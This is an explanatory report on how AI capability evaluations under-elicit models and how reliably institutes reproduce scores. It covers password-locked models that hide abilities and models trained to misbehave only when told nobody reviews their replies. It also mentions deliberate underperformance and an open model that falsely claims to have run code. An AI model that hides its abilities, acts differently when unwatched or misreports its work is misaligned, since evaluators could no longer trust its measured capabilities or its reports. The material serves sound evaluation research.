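Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile. This check is useful, but similar scores are reassuring only if the two scaffolds differ in what they give the model. Two scaffolds that both discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning could have produced similar scores that were far too low.

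## Fine-tuning, tester skill and access: how under-elicitation arises

A tester can try several scaffolds and still miss an ability that the model shows only after further training. Suppose a company has trained a model to give customers brief answers, and a tester wants to know whether it can write software. The model may answer every request with a three-line sketch. If the tester fine-tunes it on a handful of complete programs, it may start to write complete programs, even for problems unlike the examples. So few examples could hardly teach a model to program, so it must have had most of the ability already.

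Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not supply the capability itself. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt. If a reasonable prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from them.

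Fine-tuning can draw out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one, and it is often hard to tell which has happened. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for separating the two cases. The amount of training needed is a rougher guide, since a model that improves greatly after one example probably did not learn the skill from that example.

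### Models with a known hidden capability

The chemists who assayed simvastatin could measure recovery because they knew how much drug they had added. Researchers can test an elicitation method in a similar way, by hiding a capability in a model and checking how much of it the method recovers.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with passwords. For a programming test, they trained an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on examples whose answers were good if the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The finished model programmed well with the password and badly without it. Its score with the password shows how much ability there is to find, and a tester who doesn't know the password can try to reach that score by other means.

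Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one recognisable group of problems also recovered performance on the others. But when the examples were often wrong, the model stayed below its full ability no matter how many the researchers used.

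A tester who has no good examples but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its better attempts. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance when the researchers first trained the model on examples that were poor but not too poor. It can fail if the model never produces a good answer, because there is then nothing to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, neither of which changes the model's parameters. In activation steering, the tester adds a signal to the model's internal calculations while it runs. They tested the methods on password-locked models and on a tougher kind built with circuit-breaking, which trains a model's internal processing to break down on chosen inputs.

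On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual capability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden capability of the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever the evaluator has the access.

Fine-tuning can undo the training that hid the ability, whereas a prompt works only if the model still responds to it. An evaluator who checked a prompting method on multiple-choice questions would have found that it worked, but could then have missed nearly all of the same model's programming ability by relying on it.

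### Do these results apply to the models of 2026?

Greenblatt and colleagues locked abilities behind passwords, which nobody does in commercial models, and their models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. More recently, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) worked with open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five small models to misbehave only when the system message said that nobody would review the replies. One of them, for example, then stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten methods of manipulating the model's input or the start of its reply failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved ones.

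The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only about 5% of the parameters. The models with the hidden behaviour learned it faster. When the training could change all the parameters, the difference largely disappeared, because the well-behaved models learned the behaviour too. An evaluator who fine-tunes heavily therefore risks teaching a model the behaviour the test was meant to detect.

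The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The output of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes includes false claims to have run code. Training 10% of the parameters or fewer was enough to distinguish this behaviour from ones the model was not known to have, such as recommending hard drugs.

These experiments support fine-tuning as a way to find what prompts miss in 2026 models, but they tested habits the models could obviously perform, not difficult skills. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Evaluators have good reason to fine-tune a leading commercial model if they can, but not to expect that one example will be enough.

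Fine-tuning also becomes harder to rely on as models improve. It works best with expert examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has solved open problems in mathematics. To elicit abilities at that level, evaluators would have to rely more on reinforcement learning, which is less dependable.

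### The tester's skill and effort

Someone still has to choose the examples, write the prompts and notice what is going wrong. For METR's first time-horizon results, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received two to three weeks of an engineer's time, while the other models used the same scaffolds with minor changes at most (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound and say that some models may be somewhat more capable than the results show. Because the effort was unequal, part of the gap between two models could reflect differences in engineering time.

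One of their experiments shows what a tester can learn by reading the records of failed runs. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and the prompt mentioned "the AR report". The o1 model often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. In a second version, the researchers scrambled the file names and removed the title from the prompt. People took more than twice as long on this version, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With only about a hundred runs in total, chance could explain the rise, but the records show that o1 searched more widely, which is a plausible reason for it. A tester who looked only at the 34% might have concluded that o1 was bad at searching documents.

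Some of the largest corrections to reported AI capabilities are in computer security. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) recall that Google's Project Zero made straightforward changes to the agent and raised the success rates Meta had reported on two kinds of software attack, from 5% to 100% on one and from 24% to 76% on the other. On InterCode-CTF, another set of security exercises, an earlier study reported success rates of up to 40%. Researchers at Palisade Research, Petrov and Volkov's organisation, later reached 92% after five weeks of work.

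Palisade then tried opening the work to outsiders. In March 2025 it invited teams to enter AI agents in two capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string of text. The first had 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade had chosen the challenges expecting one of its own agents to solve about half of them. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19 each.

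One of those four came from a team that had spent about 500 hours on its software, and another from a participant who had spent 17. The challenges were too easy to separate the best agents, so this doesn't show that the extra time was wasted. In the second competition, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges. Palisade's best agent, which had also solved 19 in the first competition, solved only 5. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do.

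If Palisade had been the only evaluator, it would have reported a success rate of 8% instead of 32%. The competition compared whole agents, so some of the gap may come from differences between their models, but Palisade blames its own software. Competent people had built Palisade's agent, which did very well in one test but had a disabling fault in the next.

Crowdsourcing is a cheap way to expose such faults, because one team may notice what another misses, but it depends on which teams enter. Palisade invited nine security start-ups to the first competition and none accepted, although one it had not invited did enter. A low score in an open competition may therefore mean only that few skilled teams took part, though a high score is still good evidence of capability.

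### Automated elicitation

If the tester's skill limits the result, a model might do some of the tester's work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people who used AI in a capture-the-flag event. The model's reasoning was often good enough, but players wrote poor prompts or left out information it needed. Autonomous agents that wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools did better than most human teams on the same challenges and came second overall.

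The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now lists prompt optimisation by a language model as an alternative to revising prompts by hand. Kane and colleagues describe a larger automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), which repeatedly varied prompts and kept the most successful ones. The search found prompts that make the Qwen model claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Limited fine-tuning also produced the first behaviour but not the other two. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes both results more believable, at least for this model.

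Automation makes it easy to try many prompts, but someone still decides what the search is allowed to change. Varying only the wording would not have revealed that Palisade's agents needed to connect to other machines.

### Outdated models and missing settings

Readers of academic papers often can't tell how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag*, the audit quoted earlier, first appeared in May 2026 and covers 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. It measures how far the best model in each paper was behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

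The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. Papers were also falling further behind, by about 4 points a year. In papers from the first three months of 2026, the most common model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a testing date. For those papers, the audit usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Other assumptions about the delay changed the gap, but the median paper was behind under all of them.

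Testing an old model is a separate problem from poor elicitation. The score can be accurate for that model, but readers may wrongly apply it to newer ones, and about half of the abstracts encourage this by drawing conclusions about AI in general. Unreported settings are more directly an elicitation problem. Of the 524 papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode and whose full text the auditors could read, 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

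The audit did not rerun any tests, so it can't show how many scores would rise with better settings. But if a paper reports that a model failed at medical diagnosis and doesn't say whether reasoning was on, readers can't tell whether the model or the setting caused the failure.

### How much more effort should help

A simple calculation shows why effort matters even when testers are equally skilled. Suppose each elicitation attempt, such as a new prompt or a change to the scaffold, gives the model a different true average score. If these scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the attempts are independent, the best score will on average exceed the mean by the amounts below. The last column assumes a mean of 50% and a σ of 6 points.

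| Attempts | Best score above the mean, on average | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2σ | 57% |
| 20 | 1.9σ | 61% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 65% |

On the same model, an evaluator with time for 20 attempts would report a score about 4 points higher than one with time for 5, though neither made a mistake. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at 60%, only the first evaluator's result would trigger them. Going from 20 attempts to 100 adds about as much as going from 5 to 20, but takes more than five times as many extra attempts.

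Real attempts are not independent draws, because a good tester learns from each failure, which raises the average of later attempts, while a poor one may try twenty versions of the same bad idea. Occasionally one change makes a very large difference, as when a scaffold let GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. Under the bell curve, a jump of that size would be almost impossible, so a large gain may still remain even after a long run of small ones.

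### Separate tasks for tuning and reporting

The calculation used true average scores, which an evaluator never sees. Measured scores include chance error, so the highest of several tends to overestimate that prompt's true average. If twenty prompts were equally good and each score had an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score would on average be 7.5 points too high. An automated search over hundreds of prompts makes the overestimate larger.

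A prompt can also fit the tuning tasks too closely. Suppose several of the software repairs used for tuning involve dates, and the tester adds "check the date format first" to the prompt. The score will rise on those repairs, but the instruction will be useless or distracting on most others.

Evaluators therefore need to choose their method on one set of tasks and report the score from another. The International Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting tasks into three sets, one for trying out ideas by hand, one for tuning (it suggests 70 to 80% of tasks) and one, unseen during tuning, for the final score (20 to 30%). Evaluators might split a benchmark of 200 tasks into sets of 4, 146 and 50.

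Setting tasks aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. If the model solves about half the tasks, a single run on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 on all 200. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share. With 5,000 tasks, an evaluator could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score.

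Kwa and colleagues developed METR's scaffolds on tasks outside the main test suite, which guards against tailoring a scaffold to the quirks of one benchmark.

Comparing a model's scores on the tuning tasks and the evaluation tasks can show whether tuning went too far. If the model solves 70% of the tuning tasks but only 50% of equally hard evaluation tasks, the method probably fits the tuning tasks too closely. METR's elicitation guidelines suggest then also testing a less heavily tuned version of the agent, in case the tuning has lowered the final score.

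The guidelines allow some repairs after the final test has begun. For example, if a bug cut off half the instructions, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, since the failure isn't evidence of what the model can do. An evaluator who wants a low score could abuse this freedom by discarding lucky successes as faulty runs. METR therefore treats it as a warning sign if exclusions and reruns greatly lower the score.

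### Access that outside evaluators may lack

A developer's own staff can retrain a model, switch off its refusals and ask the people who built it for advice. An outside evaluator can do these things only if the developer allows it.

Without fine-tuning, the evaluator has to rely on prompts and scaffolds, and in Hofstätter and colleagues' experiment these failed to reveal the best-hidden programming ability. How much this matters depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. Someone who stole a copy of the model could fine-tune it freely, while an ordinary subscriber might not be able to. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model online without giving them a copy of it, and Kane and colleagues suggest that such services could be adapted for audits.

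Without a version of the model that doesn't refuse, an evaluator may mistake unwillingness for inability. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 security tasks and solves 42 of the other 70. Its score is 42%, but it solved 60% of the tasks it attempted, and someone who found a way around the refusals might get about 60% on all 100. The evaluator can count refusals separately, but can't know whether the model would have solved those 30 tasks as often as the rest.

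Reasoning traces, the records of a model's thinking before it answers, help a tester see why a run failed. A trace might show that the model misread the instructions, which a clearer prompt could fix, or that it interpreted them correctly but failed to find an approach. Models may also deliberately underperform, and traces are one place to look for signs of this.

Developer advice can save an evaluator from a basic error in setting up the model. Such an error can greatly lower a score, as in the ARC-AGI-3 case, where OpenAI roughly tripled its model's score by changing two settings. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, it received an assurance that OpenAI had shared every technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR says it had not verified this.

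Small restrictions can matter too. The interface METR used in that evaluation could not return several responses to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR compensated by allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at that point. An evaluator who kept the previous limit might have cut the model off early.

Access has improved, at least for some evaluators. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version that OpenAI calls "railfree", the raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold and answers to a questionnaire. This gave METR much of what it needed to avoid under-elicitation. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published.

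### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators can't tell from a score whether elicitation is complete, because they can always try another prompt and don't know the highest score the model could reach. METR's 2024 guidelines give a rule for deciding when to stop, based on the kinds of failure that remain.

They call a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a crash, or an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having most of its budget left. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff is a failure with an easy fix that could cause harm elsewhere. For instance, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could check less, but it might then make more mistakes on other tasks.

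The evaluator works through the failures on the tuning tasks and can stop after fixing all the spurious ones and addressing every major type. If new types keep appearing, addressing the five most important is enough. An outsider can check this by reading the failed runs in the final test and seeing whether each has a written explanation that fits the rule.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether failures fall into these groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The limit of five is a practical choice, and a sixth fix could still be important.

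Other evidence can show whether the elicitation effort was enough for the decision at hand. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then looked for reasons this could be far too low. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold gave an estimate below one hour, although METR could not run it on exactly the same tasks. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget would probably have added little. METR also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the original margin of error of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

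Each check covers only some of the possible errors. If a score levels off as the budget grows, a still larger budget will not help, but a different method might. Reading only the failed runs tends to raise the estimate, because nobody looks for successes that the model did not deserve. Together, the checks make a very large underestimate less likely. That was enough for METR, because its conclusion would have changed only if the true figure had been much higher.

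Success rates should fall as tasks get harder, so a model that often fails tasks that take people five minutes but solves many that take an hour probably has a fault in its set-up. METR's guidelines also ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat that score.

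## What happened when several institutes tested the same model

Government AI institutes have held three joint exercises since November 2024 to find out how far their testing methods agree. They organised the exercises through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network confirmed its new name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The first exercise comes closest to an interlaboratory comparison, because three institutes tested one model on the same questions and published their scores side by side.

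### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for two benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passages provided don't answer. Both were already too easy to separate the best models, but the institutes wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about Llama. Their staff met weekly and recorded the settings they chose.

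| Test | US | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 77.5 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 percentage points apart. The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their scoring code picked the final answer out of the reply and in how many tokens they let the model use for reasoning.

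Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so if Singapore ran all of them, the correction added about 83 correct answers. More than 60% of the failures it had first counted came from faults in the test. The US and Singapore scores were then 0.2 points apart, while the UK, which had used different examples, scored about 1.5 points below both. The examples may explain that gap, but the institutes did not test this.

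On SQuAD2.0, the institutes wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples. The US gave no examples but had the model reason before answering. It also wrote much more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving them.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (here, the share of the model's words that belong in the answer) with recall (the share of the answer's words that the model gave). If the answer is "Hastings" and the model writes "near Hastings", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. A model therefore loses marks for needless words even when it finds the right place in the passage, so prescriptive instructions could raise scores by trimming answers as well as by improving the reading. The US changed the reasoning and the instructions together,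 so nobody can tell how much of its 9.4-point lead over the UK came from each.

### The laboratory calculation

A chemist would begin by calculating the standard deviation of the three results. The first GSM8K scores have a mean of 93.7 and differ from it by 2.7, 1.1 and −3.8 points. The squares of these differences sum to 22.9. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of institutes, gives 11.5, and the square root is 3.4 points. Since each institute supplied one result, this corresponds to s_R, the reproducibility standard deviation.

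| Test | Standard deviation across institutes | Reported uncertainty | Ratio | Two institutes should differ by less than (95% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 3.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 6 | 9.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 13 | 13 |

For food laboratories, the spread between laboratories is typically about twice the spread within one. The ratio for the debugged GSM8K results looks similar. In the other two rows it looks much higher, and a reader who expected another institute's result to fall within "82.7 ± 0.3" would have been badly wrong.

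The ratios in the table are rough and probably too low, because the reported uncertainties are not strictly repeatability. They match the standard error calculated from the score and the number of questions alone, which for 94.8% on 1,319 problems is √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319), or 0.6 points. This standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the institute drew new questions of the same kind each time. Repeatability is the variation between repeats on the same questions. It is normally smaller, because questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to it.

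Three participants are also very few, as IUPAC's rules for chemists normally require eight laboratories. If the three were a random sample of evaluators whose scores followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to about six times it. For the debugged GSM8K results, that is 0.5 to 5.5 points. But the institutes weren't a random sample, since they had volunteered and were in weekly contact. Less experienced evaluators might disagree more.

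The pilot provides one clear case, which is enough to show that competent institutes testing the same model on the same questions can disagree by many times their stated uncertainty. It also shows why they disagreed on GSM8K, since the score changed when they corrected the faults.

The three SQuAD2.0 results differ by up to 4.7 points, but as fixed-protocol scores they measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. They can also be treated as lower bounds on attainable capability, in which case the US score of 82.7 is the most informative. That score may be somewhat too high, because it is unclear from the published account whether the US institute improved its prompt on separate questions from the ones used for the reported score.

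### Languages and scoring, February 2025

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise, which covered ten languages and two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Most of the exercise tested safeguards rather than capability. For example, a prompt might ask for help with tax fraud, and the scorer had to decide whether the reply was acceptable. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used a third model as the judge. Native speakers at the institutes then marked the same replies.

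Japan and Australia also reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings, on slightly different set-ups. No more than two institutes tested in each language, so the exercise could not usefully estimate how much results varied between institutes, but it did show how much a result depends on who marks it.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full counts for 400 Japanese prompts. The judge model accepted 359 of the first model's replies, while the human markers accepted 319. For the second model, the counts were 389 and 370. If the humans were right, the judge's acceptance rate was about 10 percentage points too high for the first model and 5 points too high for the second. Using the same judge for both models therefore did not make the comparison fair, since the gap between them was 7.5 points under the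 judge and almost 13 under the humans.

Across all the tests, the judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Usually the judge had accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The judge ruled that it had done so, even though it replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012".

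The human markers were an imperfect reference too. They could see which model had written each reply and what the judge had decided, which may have biased their verdicts towards the judge's. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. Canada's team marked the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016, so a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* was no longer a request for anything illegal.

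Translation changed the test material. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which is more innocent. In another prompt, the translator turned "Hello" into "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word. In a chemical trial, the equivalent would be sending each laboratory a slightly different powder. Differences in scores between languages may therefore reflect the translator's choices as much as the model's safeguards.

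The exercise also included computer security tests, for which the members agreed on all the prompts beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that this saved time compared with November, when the institutes had to reconcile their methods afterwards. But the UK ran both security benchmarks, so the results don't show whether several institutes would have got the same scores.

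### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, meaning models that work through a task with tools. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran its computer security tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the Office's role, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The institutes ran two downloadable models, labelled E and F, on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode-CTF. They used the same software and a shared baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts at each task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each institute then varied different settings.

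This design resembles a ruggedness trial split between laboratories. It is less suited to measuring disagreement between institutes. Seah and colleagues' statistical model has terms for the settings, the benchmark and the AI model, but none for the institute. If one institute's server had lowered its scores, the analysis could have attributed the drop to whatever setting that institute was varying.

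Most of the changes made little difference. Neither of the two alternative prompts had a significant effect. Removing a tool didn't either, because the agents found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. Newer models have made good use of much larger token budgets, so this result shouldn't be generalized to them.

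Temperature mattered for only one of the models. On InterCode-CTF, Model E's average score fell by about 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, while Model F's changed little. A likely reason is that Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens, with a top-p of 0.95, while Model E had neither restriction. The same temperature therefore gave Model E much more freedom to pick unlikely tokens. An instruction to "use temperature 1.0" would have looked like a common protocol without being one. (The recommendations at the end of the report name Model F as the sensitive one, as does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, but the detailed results point to Model E.)

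The institutes also found faults in the tasks. One InterCode-CTF prompt told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of the affected tasks could still be solved another way, so these percentages don't show how many points the models lost.

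Institutes that use the same software are exposed to the same faults of this kind. Three evaluators running the "encrypt.txt" task with the same software would have got similar scores that were all too low, just as the repeated iodine readings after extraction with acid were close to each other but too low.

In the other half of the exercise, Singapore tested two agents in nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. On average, two judge models disagreed with the human markers on about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were usually more lenient. This time the organisers kept the judges' verdicts separate from the marking sheets to avoid influencing the markers.

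Translating the tools as well as the prompts caused further problems. A tool failed if the translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. On the privacy tasks, Model B's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspects the cause was weaker ability rather than better safeguards, since the agents often couldn't use the Farsi tools well enough to do harm.

The chapters on French and Farsi give different pass rates for Model A in English, 60% and 57.1% respectively, even though both used the same marked data. This may be because one team left out tasks the markers could not assess and the other counted them.

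The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces further guidance, particularly on agents, but mentions no fourth joint exercise.

### When a developer and an outside tester disagree

Outside the network, the most common comparison is between a developer's own score and an independent one. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same test sixteen times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3, a gap of about twenty correct answers out of 198 questions. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap but could not tell which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

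A larger gap appeared with OpenAI's o3 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 could score over 25%, but Epoch AI measured about 10% after the model's release in April 2025. OpenAI's higher figure came from a version with more computing power than the public one, and perhaps a better scaffold. The two organisations also used different editions of the problem set, with 180 and 290 problems. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch AI's. Much of the gap came from comparing OpenAI's best case with Epoch AI's ordinary case.

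Testers sometimes leave out part of a benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems on o3 and o4-mini because of technical trouble. Suppose a model solved 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed the other 23, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. A second tester who ran the full set could report a score about 3 points lower even if neither tester made an error.

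Large disagreements like these attract attention, but they are a poor guide to how often testers disagree. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own for leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most were close. GPQA-Diamond needs only one reply per question, a choice of four letters, so two testers have few ways to diverge. Their agreement is weak evidence about tests that need a scaffold, where the developer and the benchmark's organiser can get very different scores from the same model, as with ARC-AGI-3.

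### What made the results agree

The GSM8K pilot is the best evidence on this question, because the institutes recorded their results before and after they reconciled them. The US and Singapore had shared instructions and used the same model, problems and worked examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The gap closed only after they compared code and read the transcripts. A written protocol could have specified the token limit and the rule for extracting answers, but only if someone had already realised that these details mattered.

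The Claude 3.5 Sonnet case supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI had Anthropic's score but not enough detail about how the company had obtained it, so it could not check its general explanation for the difference. If the two organizations had exchanged transcripts, they could have checked whether, on the twenty or so questions where their results differed, the model had reasoned differently or the scoring code had parsed its answers incorrectly.

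AI evaluators have an advantage over chemists here because they can send each other a complete copy of the test software, whereas a laboratory can't send another its analyst's manual skill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now recommends that evaluators keep full logs, check early results against published scores and investigate any large gap. Exchange is harder when the tests concern dangerous knowledge. In an article that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as weapons-related questions.

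The institutes' agreement also differs from the kind chemists measure in a collaborative trial, where participants work separately. The three institutes reached the 0.9-point spread on GSM8K after working together to explain their differences, so it shows how closely they could agree with help. The original 3.4-point spread is a better, though rough, guide for an evaluator working alone. Without the other two results, Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its 89.9%.

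Comparing results across institutes also exposes an error made by one institute more easily than an error they all share. A low score next to two high ones prompts a search for faults. If all three institutes had used the same faulty scoring code or the same lenient judge, their scores would have matched and nobody would have looked for a problem. Someone still has to check the shared software, and at least one evaluator should build the test independently.

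## Fixed protocols, reference models and full reporting

The institutes in the GSM8K pilot closed most of the gap between their results by reading one another's code and transcripts. An evaluator working alone can't do that, but can follow a common procedure, test a shared reference model alongside the new one, or report enough detail for others to repeat the test.

### Fixed protocols and shared software

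Two sets of official guidance cover tests that a computer runs and scores. NIST published its draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a guide mainly for outside evaluators, which still cited the January draft.

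Under the network's rule, which draws on NIST's draft, evaluators should always score results in the same way but standardise prompts and settings only when their purpose calls for it.

Grading has to stay constant because a change of grader can make scores differ even when the answers are the same. Suppose two models both write "about 5 mg" where the answer key has "5 mg". If the first model's grader accepts this and the second's rejects it, the models get different scores. The table applies this rule to three common questions.

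| Question | Marking | Prompt, settings and scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Which model scores higher under the same conditions? | Same for all | Same for all |
| How much can each model do? | Same for all | Tuned to each model |
| How well will a model work in a particular product? | Same for all | As close as possible to the product's own |

Evaluators fix a procedure by sharing software. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, both include many public benchmarks. The evaluator chooses a benchmark, a model and the settings, and the software sends each question to the model, handles connection errors and logs the results. A second evaluator can run the same code instead of rebuilding the test from a description. The network also advises evaluators to number each version of a test and record the exact code behind every result.

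Two evaluators who use different software packages may be running different tests under the same name. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7% on the multiple-choice test MMLU with one package and 48.8% with another. Using one package everywhere would remove that gap, but any fault in it, like the misnamed "encrypt.txt" file in the third joint exercise, would then affect everyone's results.

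A single prompt or scaffold can also favour some models, because developers train their models differently. For example, one developer might train its model to edit a file by listing the changed lines, while another might train its model to rewrite the whole file. A scaffold that accepts only lists of changed lines would favour the first model.

An evaluator can fix the method for choosing each model's prompt instead of fixing the prompt itself. For example, an automatic optimiser might try 20 prompts per model on the same tuning tasks, and the evaluator would then run each model's best prompt on the tasks held back for the final score. Every model gets the same tuning effort, though the prompts may differ. This takes more model runs than using one fixed prompt, and the optimiser may be better at writing prompts for some models than for others.

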